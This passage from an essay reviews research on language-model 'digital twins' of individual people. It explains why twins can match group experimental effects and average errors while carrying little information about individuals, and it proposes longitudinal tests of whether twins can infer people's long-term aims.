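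Participants also played five economic games for real money, in which they chose how much to share with or entrust to others. The interviews and surveys did not improve the twins' predictions of these choices, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to infer goals. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with everything, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21, so there was room to do better. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how those values affect what they do when something is at stake.

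### Right about the group and wrong about the person

Researchers often judge simulated people by whether they reproduce the results of experiments. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, show that twins can pass this test without containing any information about individuals. They used the Twin-2K-500 twins to recreate 12 comparisons, including one in which people become more willing to take a risk when the options are worded as losses instead of gains. The change of wording moved people's answers by 0.761 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.941, a fairly good match. But among people who had read the same wording, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.003.

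This can happen because the average doesn't depend on which twin gave which answer. If the answers of all the twins that read about losses were shuffled among them at random, the average for that wording and the effect of the wording would stay the same, but each twin would have another twin's answer. With a correlation of 0.003, the real twins were hardly better than shuffled ones. Shuffling actions between people also made no difference to the composite agent in the first section.

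The median correlation across the comparisons was 0.028. The highest was 0.260, in an experiment where the twins predicted the wrong direction for the group effect. Even at 0.260, adding unlimited twins to a study of 1,000 people would improve precision no more than adding about 72 participants.

A twin can score well on some measures of similarity without distinguishing one person from another. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found high correlations when comparing each twin with its person across many questions, but much lower ones when comparing twins' and people's answers to a single question across many people. If most people rate honesty at 7 and golf at 2, a twin that gives those ratings for everybody will closely match most people's profiles but won't identify the people who rate golf highly.

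Low average error can mislead in a similar way. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. For openness to experience, on a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4 had an average error of 0.50, but the error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of people and 1.1 for the least open quarter. Most people in this sample scored high, so guessing high worked well on average. Two smaller models had an error of 0.47 without reading any posts.

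The models in that study are old, and newer ones may infer more from a person's posts. Reporting errors separately for unusual people, as Di Cursi and colleagues did, would show whether they do. An analyst using shrinkage can calculate in advance who will be predicted less accurately, but finding this out for a language model takes an experiment. Peng and colleagues found that their twins were more accurate for people with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance, and for people with more education and income.

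### Has anyone tested long-term aims?

None of these experiments tests whether a twin can predict what its person wants in ten years, or what she will do then. The Twin-2K-500 survey measures people's patience and present bias, but the twins receive those answers as background, and nobody has checked the answers against later saving or studying. Toubia and colleagues and Park and colleagues retested participants within weeks. The German panel has followed people since 1984, but Kinzinger and Hartmann used only the 2023 wave, so they predicted some of a person's answers from other answers in the same snapshot.

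Of the studies that use longer records, *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) comes nearest to testing predictions about later life. It turns the events in panel members' lives into sentences and trains a language model to forecast what happened to them next. This is the right kind of data, but a correct forecast doesn't explain the outcome, as in the earlier example of the student who drops out of medicine.

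*Individual Turing Test* (2026) used more than ten years of one volunteer's private messages. Language models wrote replies in the volunteer's name, but the replies did not convince people who knew the volunteer. So a long record of one person's life doesn't guarantee a good imitation. However, a model that fails to sound like someone might still correctly infer a long-term goal, such as saving for a farm.

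*What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (2026) studies people's aims directly. Its system, Tempo, observed 14 people's computer use for a week and drafted a list of each person's long-term goals, which the person could correct. Participants found the lists accurate, and many of the goals extended well beyond that week. This method avoids pooling data across people, and asking them to correct the inferences is a good idea. But people readily accept general descriptions of themselves, so their approval is stronger evidence if they also reject lists written for somebody else. Longer studies are also needed to find out whether the goals last.

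A proper test would build each twin from records that stop at a set date, store its predictions, and then follow the same people until they face a choice where their possible aims would lead to different decisions. For medical students, this might be the choice of specialty. If 10% of them become surgeons, a twin that never predicts surgery is right 90% of the time, so the test should measure whether the twins of future surgeons gave surgery a higher probability than their classmates' twins did. The twins' predictions should also be compared with the average for people with the same demographics, a continuation of the person's past behaviour, and the person's own stated plan, since there is little reason to build a twin if asking the person works just as well.

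Correct predictions would not show why she chose her specialty, because her grades might have ruled out the one she preferred. The researchers would need to vary her circumstances, as in the example of the school that guarantees a pass, and check whether the twin predicts how she in particular responds. They would also need to ask about her aims more than once, in case these change. The twin would have to change with her, which current twins may not do well. When Zhang and Ma changed the date and the news in prompts about the COVID-19 pandemic, accuracy moved by no more than half a percentage point for three of the four models.

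Researchers could avoid waiting ten years by using an old panel. They could build twins from what people said in the 1990s and compare the predictions with what those people went on to do. The language model would have some hindsight, because its training text describes how the economy and the job market turned out. But a twin built only from demographics would have the same hindsight, so if the full twin predicted better, the improvement would have to come from what the person had said.
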